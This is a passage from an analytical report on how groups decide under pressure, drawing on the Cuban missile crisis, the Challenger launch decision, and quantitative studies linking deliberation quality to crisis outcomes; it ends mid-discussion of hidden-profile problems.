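On the most dangerous day of the crisis, Kennedy and his advisers had to interpret two letters from Khrushchev. The first, a long, rambling message sent the evening before, on Friday 26 October, suggested that Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. An official at the Soviet embassy had given an American journalist a clearer version, in which the missiles would leave in return for that promise.

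On Saturday morning Kennedy read out a news report that Khrushchev would remove his missiles if the United States removed its own from Turkey. The American missiles were 15 Jupiters, which were already obsolete. Rusk later recalled being told that a tourist with a small rifle could shoot holes in them from the road. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, Stern follows the argument that came next.

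Kennedy said at once that, to any rational person, "it will look like a very fair trade". Nearly all his advisers disagreed. Bundy, Nitze and the State Department's George Ball feared that Turkey would feel betrayed and that other NATO members would doubt American promises. Bundy told the president that everyone in the government who dealt with the alliance took this view. Kennedy answered that the alternative was 500 bombing sorties in a week and possibly an invasion, "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey". The allies might applaud a refusal now, he said, but they would think differently once the Soviets seized Berlin.

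Rusk proposed a reply that put off the question of Turkey, and President Kennedy objected that this amounted to rejecting the offer. Robert Kennedy, Sorensen and Thompson urged him to accept the terms of Friday's letter and leave Saturday's aside. The president predicted that Khrushchev would raise Turkey again after two or three more days of work on the missile sites, but he eventually agreed to try their approach.

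Then news arrived that a missile had shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The group discussed whether Soviets or Cubans had fired it, and McNamara suggested destroying the missile battery the next day, but Kennedy put off any response. Members later remembered this as a turning point, but the transcript shows only several minutes of discussion before Kennedy steered the group back to Turkey.

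In the early evening Kennedy invited eight of the members into the Oval Office. His brother Robert was about to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Kennedy wanted advice on what Robert should say. Rusk suggested a private assurance that the Jupiters would leave Turkey once the crisis was over, on condition that Moscow kept it secret. The group agreed quickly, and also agreed to tell nobody outside the room.

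Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at 7.45. In his memoir, he wrote that he ruled out any bargain and merely mentioned that the missiles in Turkey were due to leave anyway. Dobrynin's cable to Moscow that night, published by the National Security Archive, reads more like an offer. Dobrynin reported that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey, but needed four to five months to remove the missiles and could say nothing in public. In 1989 Sorensen, who had edited the memoir, admitted cutting a passage from Robert Kennedy's diary that explicitly called the removal part of the deal.

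ExComm met again at nine. According to the Office of the Historian's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962), Kennedy approved McNamara's proposal to call up 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 personnel. He also read out a message from NATO's military commander about the difficulty of trading Cuban missiles for Turkish ones. Members he had left out of the Oval Office meeting did not know that his brother had just discussed such a trade with Dobrynin. Khrushchev accepted the American terms the next morning.

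### Who decided?

ExComm could only advise, so formally the president decided everything. In practice, different people took part in different decisions:

| Decision on 27 October | Who took part |
|---|---|
| Accept the terms of Friday's letter in the public reply | The full ExComm |
| Put off a response to the loss of the U-2 | The full ExComm |
| Give a secret assurance about the missiles in Turkey | Nine people, by Bundy's count |
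| Prepare a public trade through the United Nations if all else failed | Kennedy, Rusk and a former UN official, Andrew Cordier |

Bundy counted nine people in the Oval Office, but Sorensen remembered six and Rusk five. The last plan stayed secret until 1987. If Rusk gave the signal, Cordier would have asked the UN secretary-general to propose that both sides remove their missiles, so that Kennedy could accept a neutral proposal instead of a Soviet one.

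Welch and Blight conclude that if Kennedy was making the crucial choices with a few trusted advisers, it may hardly have mattered by then whether the full group was avoiding groupthink. The full group would almost certainly have voted against an open missile trade. Kennedy kept that option alive because he was willing to overrule his advisers, but the same authority had let him go ahead with the Bay of Pigs invasion. ExComm's procedures did not ensure that the person with the final say would be the one most afraid of war.

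The long argument may still have improved the result. The main objection was that an open trade would damage NATO, and the secret assurance avoided most of that damage. The smaller meeting also included people who had disagreed with the president, since Bundy, Ball and Thompson had all argued against a trade that day. But the members who were not invited could not point out flaws in the plan, such as the harm a leak could do.

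Scholars disagree about how far the full group changed Kennedy's mind. Welch and Blight think Thompson's knowledge of the Soviets persuaded Kennedy to try Friday's terms. Stern thinks the recordings show that Kennedy agreed largely to placate his advisers, and that his wish for a trade hardened as they resisted it. The outcome does not settle whether Thompson was right about Khrushchev, because the secret assurance accompanied the public letter and nobody can say whether the letter alone would have been enough.

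### What the group did not know, and what it did not ask

Some of the group's ignorance was unavoidable. Coleman reports that American intelligence had spotted 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles in Cuba and estimated that there were between 17,000 and 22,000 Soviet troops, when there were about 42,000. It could not tell whether any nuclear warheads had reached the island. Warheads had arrived, including some for short-range weapons that Soviet forces could have used against an invading army. American scholars learned of these short-range warheads only in 1992, when a Soviet general revealed them at a conference in Havana. The invasion that several members had favoured could therefore have started a nuclear war.

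Members also failed to ask questions that they could have asked. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, criticises the "poor intellectual quality" of the discussions. The group never systematically examined Soviet motives. Nobody suggested that Khrushchev might be protecting Cuba from an American attack, although some members knew that the CIA had been sending sabotage teams there. Charles Bohlen, another former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy on 18 October recommending diplomacy first, since stronger measures would still be available if it failed. Bernstein found no sign that anyone in the group pressed the idea.

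The group also gave little thought to accidents. On 27 October a second U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to help it. A Soviet submarine captain apparently came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled these events. Welch and Blight put the odds that Kennedy would have chosen war at "next to zero" because he was so willing to trade, but their estimate covers only deliberate decisions.

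The group might also have asked whether the missiles were worth a confrontation. McNamara, Bundy and Kennedy agreed that the missiles did not greatly increase the military threat. But Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviets against placing them in Cuba, and on the first day he remarked, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." ExComm debated its options thoroughly, but they all started from the commitment Kennedy had already made.

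### One good outcome

Sorensen reported that Kennedy afterwards put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even. If a very good process would certainly have kept the peace and a poor one would have had an even chance of doing so, peace was only twice as likely under the good process. If the poor process had two chances in three, peace was only 1.5 times as likely under the good one. Someone who began by doubting ExComm's methods would therefore have little reason to change their mind. Peace also depended on Khrushchev, and no American procedure could improve his deliberations.

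For decades, people misunderstood even the outcome of the crisis. Two major datasets on international conflicts record it as an American victory, a verdict that many historians dispute, according to the Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship*. Secrecy made the assurance about Turkey possible, but it also hid the deal from people who had to draw lessons from the crisis, including Lyndon Johnson, who had sat on ExComm. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have been more willing to negotiate over Vietnam if he had known about Kennedy's concession.

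## What do pressure and ambiguous warnings do to a group?

The members of ExComm knew that a mistake could start a nuclear war, while most participants in experiments on group decisions risk little more than a small payment. If people reason better when more depends on the answer, those experiments may understate how well groups like ExComm decide.

### Do higher stakes sharpen judgement?

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this idea with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. After two unpaid questions, each student answered two more for a possible bonus of about $1.30 or about $130, assigned at random. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student earned in a month. The questions covered four errors: neglecting base rates, choosing the wrong cards in the Wason task, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it) and accepting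 a tempting but wrong answer. In an example of the last kind, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 shillings but costs 5.

Students offered the larger bonus spent 39 per cent longer on each question. They did clearly better only on the tempting questions, where the share of correct answers rose from 38 to 48 per cent. On the other tasks, any change was small enough to be due to chance. For the most abstract versions of the base-rate and card problems, the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about four percentage points. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between 40 and 90 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The researchers had asked 68 economists and students to predict the results, and on average the forecasters expected much larger gains.

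Extra effort seems to help people who only need to doubt their first answer. It helps much less when people lack the right method, and a group of such people would have the same trouble. If five people answered the tempting questions independently, the larger bonus would raise the chance of a correct majority from 28 to 46 per cent, still less than half.

The students worked alone, could win money but not lose it, and had more time than any of them used. They also could not look for more evidence, which a cabinet can do. The experiment is evidence against the idea that high stakes correct faulty reasoning, but it shows little about the effects of fear or haste.

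### Threat and time pressure

A threat may make a group think less well. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that individuals, groups and organisations all become more rigid when they feel threatened. Under the theory, a threat is any outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests (Amabile and Conti, 1999). People under threat take in less information from fewer sources, and influence passes to fewer people higher in the hierarchy. Both changes push the group towards whatever response it has practised most.

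A well-practised response may be right for a familiar emergency. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review of later research, concludes that such responses sometimes work but often do harm when the threat is large and new. Staw and his co-authors based their argument on existing studies of stress and conformity, not a new experiment. More than 40 years later, in *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) were still asking researchers to clarify which threats make people rigid and under what conditions.

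The factory experiment by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues only partly supports the theory, because threat led to worse solutions only in the cohesive groups. The researchers scored the solutions but did not measure whether one member took control.

Time pressure often comes with a threat, but it is a separate problem. The Nairobi students who improved also took longer to answer, which a group with a deadline may be unable to do. A hurried group has less time to consult outsiders or hear from its quieter members, even if nobody is afraid. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) suggests that crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and speak up, can make a group less rigid in an emergency.

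Concentrating control is not always a mistake. Kennedy's small Oval Office meeting produced the secret assurance about Turkey. The effect depends on who keeps control and what they know. In the best-documented American case of a group deciding under time pressure with ambiguous warnings, the people who knew most about the danger lost their influence over the decision.

### The night before the Challenger launch

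On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber seals called O-rings closed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, had warned that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed that evening from the testimony of people who by then knew the shuttle had been lost.

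The engineers learned of the forecast on the afternoon of 27 January and had a few hours to prepare. They were still writing and faxing charts when the main teleconference was due to begin. It connected 34 people, 18 from Thiokol and 16 from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. They were at Thiokol's plant in Utah, at Marshall in Alabama, and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where the shuttle was waiting.

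Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, explained that a cold ring is stiffer and takes longer to move into place. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the rings were at about 53°F (12°C), and hot gas got past the first ring in two joints and left black soot behind it. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do so. With temperatures below freezing forecast for launch time, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings any colder than 53°F.

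Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that nothing in the charts changed the reasoning behind earlier launches. He also said that a limit of 53°F might delay the launch until April, although he later doubted that Thiokol's people in Utah had heard this. Some evidence supported the managers. A flight launched at 75°F had also let gas past a ring, and four motors that Thiokol had fired on the ground at about 50°F had not.

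Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the boosters, asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the Utah group stayed off the line for about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their case with a sketch and photographs until they saw that the managers were not listening. The other engineers said nothing. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then agreed to recommend launching, without polling the engineers.

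When the call resumed, Kilminster read the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. He could infer little from the silence, because the engineers in Utah had just lost the argument to their bosses. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, Marshall's staff did not know that Thiokol's senior managers were in the room or that they had overruled their engineers.

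Thirty-four people are too many to count as a small group, but the four managers who changed the recommendation do count as one. Their conduct fits the threat-rigidity theory, since control passed from about fourteen people to four, and those four relied on the reasoning that had justified earlier launches. This is only one case, though, and managers often make the final decision even when nobody feels threatened.

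### What the temperature records showed

O-rings in these joints had shown heat damage on seven earlier flights, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F. Among those seven flights there was no clear link between cold and damage, and the coldest and warmest had the most. The pattern appears only when the flights without damage are added:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
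| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. That figure slightly overstates the evidence that temperature mattered, because the cutoff at four flights was chosen after seeing the results. The Rogers Commission found that the Challenger managers had compared only the flights with damage.

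Accounts differ about what the engineers' charts showed. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, who re-examined the launch in 1989, write that a plot of the damaged flights played an important part in the discussion. Cherry reprints their introduction in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout. *The Challenger Accident* reports that Thiokol's charts never plotted damage against temperature. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, say that the engineers had asked for the launch temperatures of earlier flights and had not received them. Boisjoly had an interest in defending the engineers, but this account would explain why they did not draw a chart that seems obvious in hindsight.

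The engineers also had a laboratory test suggesting that cold slowed the rings' sealing. Thompson had squeezed a ring between two metal plates and then moved them slightly apart, as happens in the joint at launch. At 75°F the ring took 2.4 seconds to regain contact, and at 50°F it took more than ten minutes. In flight it had less than a second to do so. But motors fired on the ground at similar temperatures had sealed, perhaps because gas pressure pushed the rings into place. Robison and colleagues concede that the tests alone were inconclusive.

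Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used records from 23 earlier launches to estimate how the chance of damage rose as the temperature fell, and combined this with the chance that damage would lead to disaster. They put the chance of catastrophic joint failure at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, the launch temperature, and at about 2 per cent at 60°F. Waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. On these figures, launching in the cold made sense only if losing the shuttle and its crew was less than about nine times as bad as a delay.

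The 13 per cent estimate is uncertain because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of that temperature, so it depends on extending a curve far beyond the data. The statisticians also knew by then to examine temperature. The engineers had seen damage in different joints over several years, and had suspected the putty in the joints and the pressure of a leak test as well as the cold.

### Why the launch went ahead

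The Rogers Commission blamed poor communication above all. Jesse Moore, the NASA official responsible for the launch, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected, because Reinartz had decided not to tell them. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 that night about the weather at sea, where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. In 1985 Marshall had placed a formal restriction on launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the temperature limit.

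Hindsight bias may have made the launch director too sure of this. Thiokol and Marshall had also briefed NASA headquarters on O-ring damage in August 1985, and had concluded that it was safe to keep flying. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at five in the morning that the two organisations had discussed the problem and resolved it, and a better reporting system might have brought Aldrich the same message. To protect the crew, the system would have had to pass on the engineers' disagreement as well as the managers' conclusion.

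The wish to keep a contract explains the private caucus at Thiokol better than groupthink does, although the four managers may also have wanted harmony. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to please a major customer, and NASA was then inviting other companies to compete for part of the booster contract. Some writers have blamed groupthink. The silence after Reinartz's question looks like Janis's illusion of unanimity, and Marshall's managers made their preference plain, which is the part of his theory with the best support. But the participants came from two organisations in three places, and Boisjoly and Thompson argued until they saw no point in continuing. The engineers who disagreed had not persuaded themselves that the plan was safe.

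In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the organisation had gradually come to accept as normal what it had once seen as a warning. She called this process the normalisation of deviance. The records support her. Mulloy told the Commission that when the joint was designed, nobody had expected any damage to the rings. After damage appeared, engineers worked out how much a ring could lose and still seal, and managers treated anything below that amount as acceptable. By the end of 1985 Mulloy was reporting flights with damaged rings as having no anomalies.

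Each success made the next launch look safer than it was. If each of the 24 earlier launches had carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 62 per cent chance that all of them would succeed, so the record could not rule out a danger of that size.

Vaughan's explanation best fits Marshall's managers, who seem to have sincerely believed that the joint was safe. It does not explain why Boisjoly and Thompson, who knew the same history, were alarmed, or why Thiokol's managers first accepted the engineers' advice and then dropped it within an hour or so. Like Janis's theory, it comes from studying a known failure.

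### Who had to prove what

Lund told the Commission why he had changed his mind. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready. That night, he said, the managers came to think they had to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. He did not notice the change until days later. Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, described the meeting the same way.

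Marshall's managers denied that they had changed the rules. Mulloy said they had never asked Thiokol to prove that the rings would fail. They had a rationale for flying that dated to the second shuttle flight, and they wanted solid data before abandoning it. This disagreement may be partly about words. If a group treats flying as the default and asks for strong evidence before changing course, the objectors have to supply the proof, whether or not anyone says so.

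A dispute among different people the next morning followed the same pattern. Ice had formed on the launch tower, and Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter (the part that carried the crew), could not predict where it would go when the engines fired. A Rockwell vice president told NASA that the company could not assure it was safe to fly. NASA's managers did not take this as a recommendation to stop. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but also said NASA appeared to require the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. The Commission made no such formal finding about the O-rings, and the ice did not cause the accident.

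When evidence is ambiguous, a group's decision can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose a group estimates the danger at 13 per cent. It will stop if its rule is to go ahead only when the danger is below 1 per cent, but it will go ahead if its rule is to stop only when the danger is above 50 per cent. Strong evidence would lead to the same decision under either rule, but ambiguous evidence usually leaves the estimate between the two thresholds, so the side that has to prove its case loses.

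The 50 per cent standard would suit a group only if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. When a miss is far worse, those who want to go ahead should have to show that the danger is small. Even if only a few votes are needed to stop, members who think they need proof of danger may not cast them.

Putting the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead has a drawback, because nobody can prove that a shuttle launch is completely safe. Mulloy also had reason to complain about a new temperature limit proposed on the eve of a launch. McDonald told the Commission that he could see why NASA disputed the figure of 53°F, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature for which the motor was qualified. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because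 so much propellant would barely cool during a few hours of extreme cold. They could not settle the argument by citing the limit because they disagreed about which part of the rocket it covered. If NASA and Thiokol had agreed on a tested limit for the rings, the question that night would have been whether the forecast was below it.

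## Do groups that deliberate carefully get better results in crises?

Several researchers have scored sets of crises for both process quality and outcome, to see whether careful deliberation leads to better results. They needed many crises because two cases cannot show a link, even though the missile crisis ended peacefully after Kennedy's advisers debated for days, and seven people died after Thiokol's managers took about half an hour to reverse their advice against launching Challenger.

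### Nineteen American crises

*Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) examined how US presidents and their advisers handled 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973. Janis was testing part of his own theory. For each crisis, the researchers counted how many of the seven decision-making defects that his theory tries to explain were present. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected America's vital interests and the level of international conflict.

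Crises in which the decision process had many defects tended to end worse for American interests and were more likely to increase conflict. Esser counts this as support for the theory's link between a poor process and a poor decision. The finding doesn't test the rest of the theory, because a group may consider few options for reasons other than a wish for harmony, such as lack of time. But most practical advice to boards and cabinets depends on this link, since the causes of carelessness hardly matter if careful groups do no better than careless ones.

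With only 19 cases, a link has to be strong to be distinguishable from chance. On a scale where 0 is no link and 1 is a perfect one, the correlation between defects in deliberation and bad results would have to be at least 0.46 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even a correlation of 0.6 would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

### Welch's objection

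Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, checked the study against its best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that the study had serious problems, mainly because its sources looked incomplete beside newer evidence. He questioned both its conclusions and its criteria for a good process.

By then scholars had a transcript of the 27 October meetings and knew about the secret plan involving Andrew Cordier. Someone working from older histories would naturally have scored ExComm's debates, although a smaller group had settled the most important question that night. Herek, Janis and Huth replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). The exchange centred on one crisis, and the records of the other 18 were thinner.

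Random gaps in the sources add noise to the scores and make a real link between careful deliberation and good results look weaker than it is. Gaps that depend on the outcome are more damaging because they can create a false link, for instance if historians look harder for blunders after a failure.

Correcting how a few crises are classified could also change the result. Suppose that ten of the 19 crises had few defects and eight of those ended well, while nine had many defects and three ended well. The success rates are 80 and 33 per cent, and luck alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about one time in 18. If new documents show that one of the eight successful crises with few defects in fact had many, the rates become 78 and 40 per cent, and luck would produce such a gap about one time in nine. After three such corrections, the rates are 71 and 50 per cent, and the probability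 rises to one in three.

Scoring a whole crisis as one case is also questionable. In McCauley's view, ExComm first decided quickly during the missile crisis that it needed a tough military response, which he classed as groupthink, and then chose carefully among the possible responses. Giving the crisis a single score means ignoring one of these decisions or averaging them.

Coders can also disagree about the same documents. Esser's review describes two readings of the Rogers Commission's report on *Challenger*. Moorhead, Ference and Neck found all eight symptoms of groupthink and five of the seven defects, while an earlier article by Esser found five symptoms and all seven defects. On the 1980 hostage rescue in Iran, one scholar found all eight symptoms, while Tetlock's team classed the group as vigilant. Esser finds Tetlock's team more persuasive because its method was more systematic.

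### A second set of cases

The political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow repeated the test in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), using 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, none of which were among the original 19. They scored the outcomes by surveying 21 foreign policy experts, and separately used case studies to code the decision process, with a written definition for each variable. Both the structure of the group and the way it handled information were significantly related to national interests and to the level of conflict. Features of the situation mattered very little.

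A similar pattern in new cases is better evidence than either study alone. Having different people score the outcomes and the process also prevents one person's opinion of a crisis from affecting both scores, but it can't remove the effect of an opinion that everyone shares. An expert and a coder who have both read that a rescue mission was a fiasco may each mark it down for that reason.

In 2010 Schafer and Crichlow, in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, analysed 39 cases from nine administrations, again with a panel of experts. Fulton (2010), a former American diplomat who reviewed the book, counts 37 variables of four kinds:

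| Kind of variable | Number | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 11 | Threat level, allies' views, public opinion | Only one was significant |
| Group structure | 11 | How alike members are, gatekeepers who control access | Significant overall, though some variables were not |
| Group process | 8 | Poor search for information, poor survey of objectives | Significant overall, though some variables were not |
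| Leader's psychology | 7 | Self-confidence, need for power, distrust | Distrust consistently went with a worse process, in Fulton's reading |

Testing 37 variables against two outcomes gives 74 possible links. If none were real, three or four would still look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The conclusion about group structure and process is therefore safer than a claim about any single variable in the table.

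The finding that the situation hardly matters is weaker than it sounds. A study of 39 cases would miss a real correlation of 0.3 between a feature of the situation and the outcome more than half the time. Threat level and public opinion also don't measure how good the best available option was. Leaders who had no good option may have got poor results however well they deliberated.

The evidence on leaders is even more limited, because the 39 cases involved only nine leaders. Schafer and Crichlow conclude that a leader with political skill, self-confidence and a high need for power is more likely to succeed. A 1982 experiment by Fodor and Smith complicates this conclusion. Esser reports that groups whose leaders strongly wanted power brought up fewer facts and considered fewer proposals. Forceful leaders may get good results despite a poor process, perhaps because they can make others carry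 out a decision. If so, process only partly explains why some outcomes are better than others.

Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, found less support for careful procedure outside government. They studied 30 teams in organisations facing an impending crisis. The symptoms of defective decision-making did not significantly predict how well a team performed, and one of two clusters of groupthink symptoms was associated with better performance. With only 30 teams, a real correlation of 0.3 would go undetected nearly two times in three, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit from careful procedure. But the positive result for some groupthink symptoms is hard to reconcile with Janis. Perhaps confidence and unity help a team once it has to act, even if they make its choice less careful.

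### Institutions that feed the group

A careful group can still decide badly if the right information never reaches it. Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, studied how governments bring information to their leaders in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024). Its introduction, *Why Study National Security Institutions?*, describes three main arrangements:

- In integrated institutions, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers take part in the leader's decisions and can see and challenge one another's information.
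- In siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader but cannot check what the others report.
- In fragmented institutions, the leader decides largely without the agencies, which then have little reason to gather good information.

Jost's explanation relies on agencies knowing different things. Diplomats know more about whether an adversary will stand firm, and defence officials know more about the military balance. The two groups also tend to see the world differently, which gives them reasons to dispute each other's claims. Adding people does not help much unless they bring different knowledge.

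He classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared them with the countries' records in international crises. Integrated states were significantly less likely than the others to start a crisis in which they failed to achieve their main objectives. Nearly two in five leaders changed their institutions from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. This makes it less likely that a country's history or a leader's personality explains the whole pattern.

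The case studies compare the same country under different arrangements. In 1962 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, escalated a border dispute with China after sidelining defence advisers, and India lost the war that followed. By the 2001–02 crisis with Pakistan, India had integrated its institutions, and it managed that crisis better. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved a military operation in Kargil with no way to check what the army told him. The country stays the same in these comparisons, but the adversary and the military balance changed along with the arrangements.

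Jost's measure counts crises that a government started and lost. It leaves out crises that somebody else started, such as the one ExComm faced, and opportunities that a government wrongly passed up. In this report's terms, it counts misses but not false alarms. A government could improve its record just by starting fewer crises, without judging each one any better. *Decision by Design*, Jost's 2018 doctoral dissertation, covered 857 decision-making and coordinating bodies and 5,339 officials, and found that countries with stronger institutions had fewer crises. This may reflect better judgement or just more caution. Extra caution may be worth having when the stakes are extreme, but it is a different benefit from better judgement.

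Leaders also choose these institutions, and Jost argues that they integrate their agencies only when they do not see those agencies as a political threat. A leader who fears a coup may fragment the government and also start a reckless confrontation to look strong. Fear of a coup would then have caused both the fragmented institutions and the failed crisis.

Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, finds the argument convincing overall but raises a different objection. The case studies are meant to show that leaders could have avoided mistakes by using information their agencies already had. She replies that such information is rarely clear at the time and that agencies interpret it differently. Leaders may also misread accurate intelligence because it conflicts with what they already believe. When the evidence is ambiguous, better institutions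 may show a leader more of the disagreement without settling it.

Later studies mostly extend Jost's work without testing it on independent data. Jost's article in *International Studies Quarterly* again found that crisis performance depends on institutional design, using data for the same years and a case study of China's 1979 war with Vietnam. In *Decision-Making During International Crisis*, Islamoglu (2024) applied the three types to six American crises. Jost (2025) argued in *Lost in Transmission* that agencies may send foreign governments signals that differ from what the leader meant, so even a sound decision can go wrong when it is communicated.

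### Why careful groups might only look better

The most obvious problem is coders who know how a crisis ended. Suppose process has no effect on results, but coders find each of the seven defects 30 per cent of the time after a success and 45 per cent after a failure, because a failure makes them look harder. They would count an average of 2.1 defects in successes and 3.2 in failures. If half the crises succeed, hindsight alone would produce a correlation of about 0.38 between defects and failure. Outcome bias of the kind Baron and Hershey measured could easily be that large.

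Comparing careful groups with careless ones can also mislead because easy crises leave more time to deliberate. Suppose half of all crises are easy and end well 80 per cent of the time, and half are hard and end well 30 per cent of the time, whatever the group does. If groups deliberate carefully in 70 per cent of the easy crises and 30 per cent of the hard ones, careful groups will succeed 65 per cent of the time and careless ones 45 per cent, although care made no difference. If leaders instead take more trouble over hard crises, studies will underestimate the benefit of careful deliberation.

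Outcomes also depend on the other side. Schafer and Crichlow acknowledge that they measured the decision process of only one side in each crisis. This adds noise, and it could add bias if well-run governments tend to face well-run adversaries.

The studies provide the least evidence about catastrophe. If a careless process carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war in each crisis and a careful one halved it, 19 crises handled carelessly would all pass without a war 68 per cent of the time, and 19 handled carefully would do so 83 per cent of the time. Halving the risk would be an enormous gain, but a sample of this size would probably show no difference. The ratings of national interest and conflict measure milder successes and failures, and a process that improves those may not reduce the risk of catastrophe in the same proportion.

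### A better test

A stronger study would choose its cases before looking at their outcomes. It would include decisions that no historian has written a book about, since a group that calmly cancels a dangerous plan rarely becomes famous. It would also need about 85 independent crises to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, far more than any of these sets of rated crises contains.

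Coders should see only documents written before the outcome, with names and dates removed where possible. Tetlock's 1979 study partly met this standard by analysing public statements that leaders in Janis's cases made at the time, rather than historians' accounts. In the groupthink cases, leaders spoke about the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more, but they were no harsher about opponents (Esser). Leaders speak in public to persuade and may sound simpler than they are in private, so minutes and recordings would be better evidence. Two or more coders should score each case so that readers can see how often they agree.

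To account for some crises being easier than others, researchers could ask forecasters who do not know the outcome to estimate the chance of success from the facts available at the start. Groups would then get credit for doing better than forecast, so a group that succeeded in a crisis with a 90 per cent chance of success would get very little.

The hardest part of testing this is finding groups that did not choose their own procedures. A law that changed how a cabinet must consult its agencies, regardless of the leader's wishes, would allow the kind of comparison that German company law allowed for board size. Researchers could also randomly assign procedures in crisis exercises with serving officials. That would keep differences in case difficulty from biasing the comparison, but the officials would know that their mistakes had no real consequences.

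## Does dissent improve decisions, and can it be assigned?

Psychologists have randomly assigned procedures to groups, though in laboratories rather than crisis exercises, and they have studied disagreement more closely than most other procedures. A dissenter can help a group by being right, and may also help when wrong if the argument brings out facts that nobody would otherwise have mentioned.

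### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three officials must choose between going ahead with a plan and waiting. Ten equally important facts bear on the choice. Four favour going ahead, and all three officials know them. Six favour waiting, but each official knows only two of these, which the others don't know.

| | Reasons to go ahead | Reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Each official knows | 4 | 2 |
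| All three together know | 4 | 6 |

Each official sees twice as many reasons to go ahead as to wait, so in a secret ballot all of them would wrongly vote to go ahead. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem whose best answer becomes clear only if members share what each of them alone knows.

Discussion may not solve the problem, because a fact that several officials know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one knows. Suppose all three officials know the four reasons to go ahead, while each of the six reasons to wait is known to only one of them. If each official mentions any given fact he or she knows half the time, a reason all three know comes up 87.5 per cent of the time, because it goes unmentioned only if all three leave it out. A reason only one knows comes up 50 per cent of the time. On average the group hears 3.5 reasons to go ahead and 3 to wait, although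 nobody has argued unfairly. It hears more reasons to wait, on average, only if the officials mention more than about 63 per cent of what they know.

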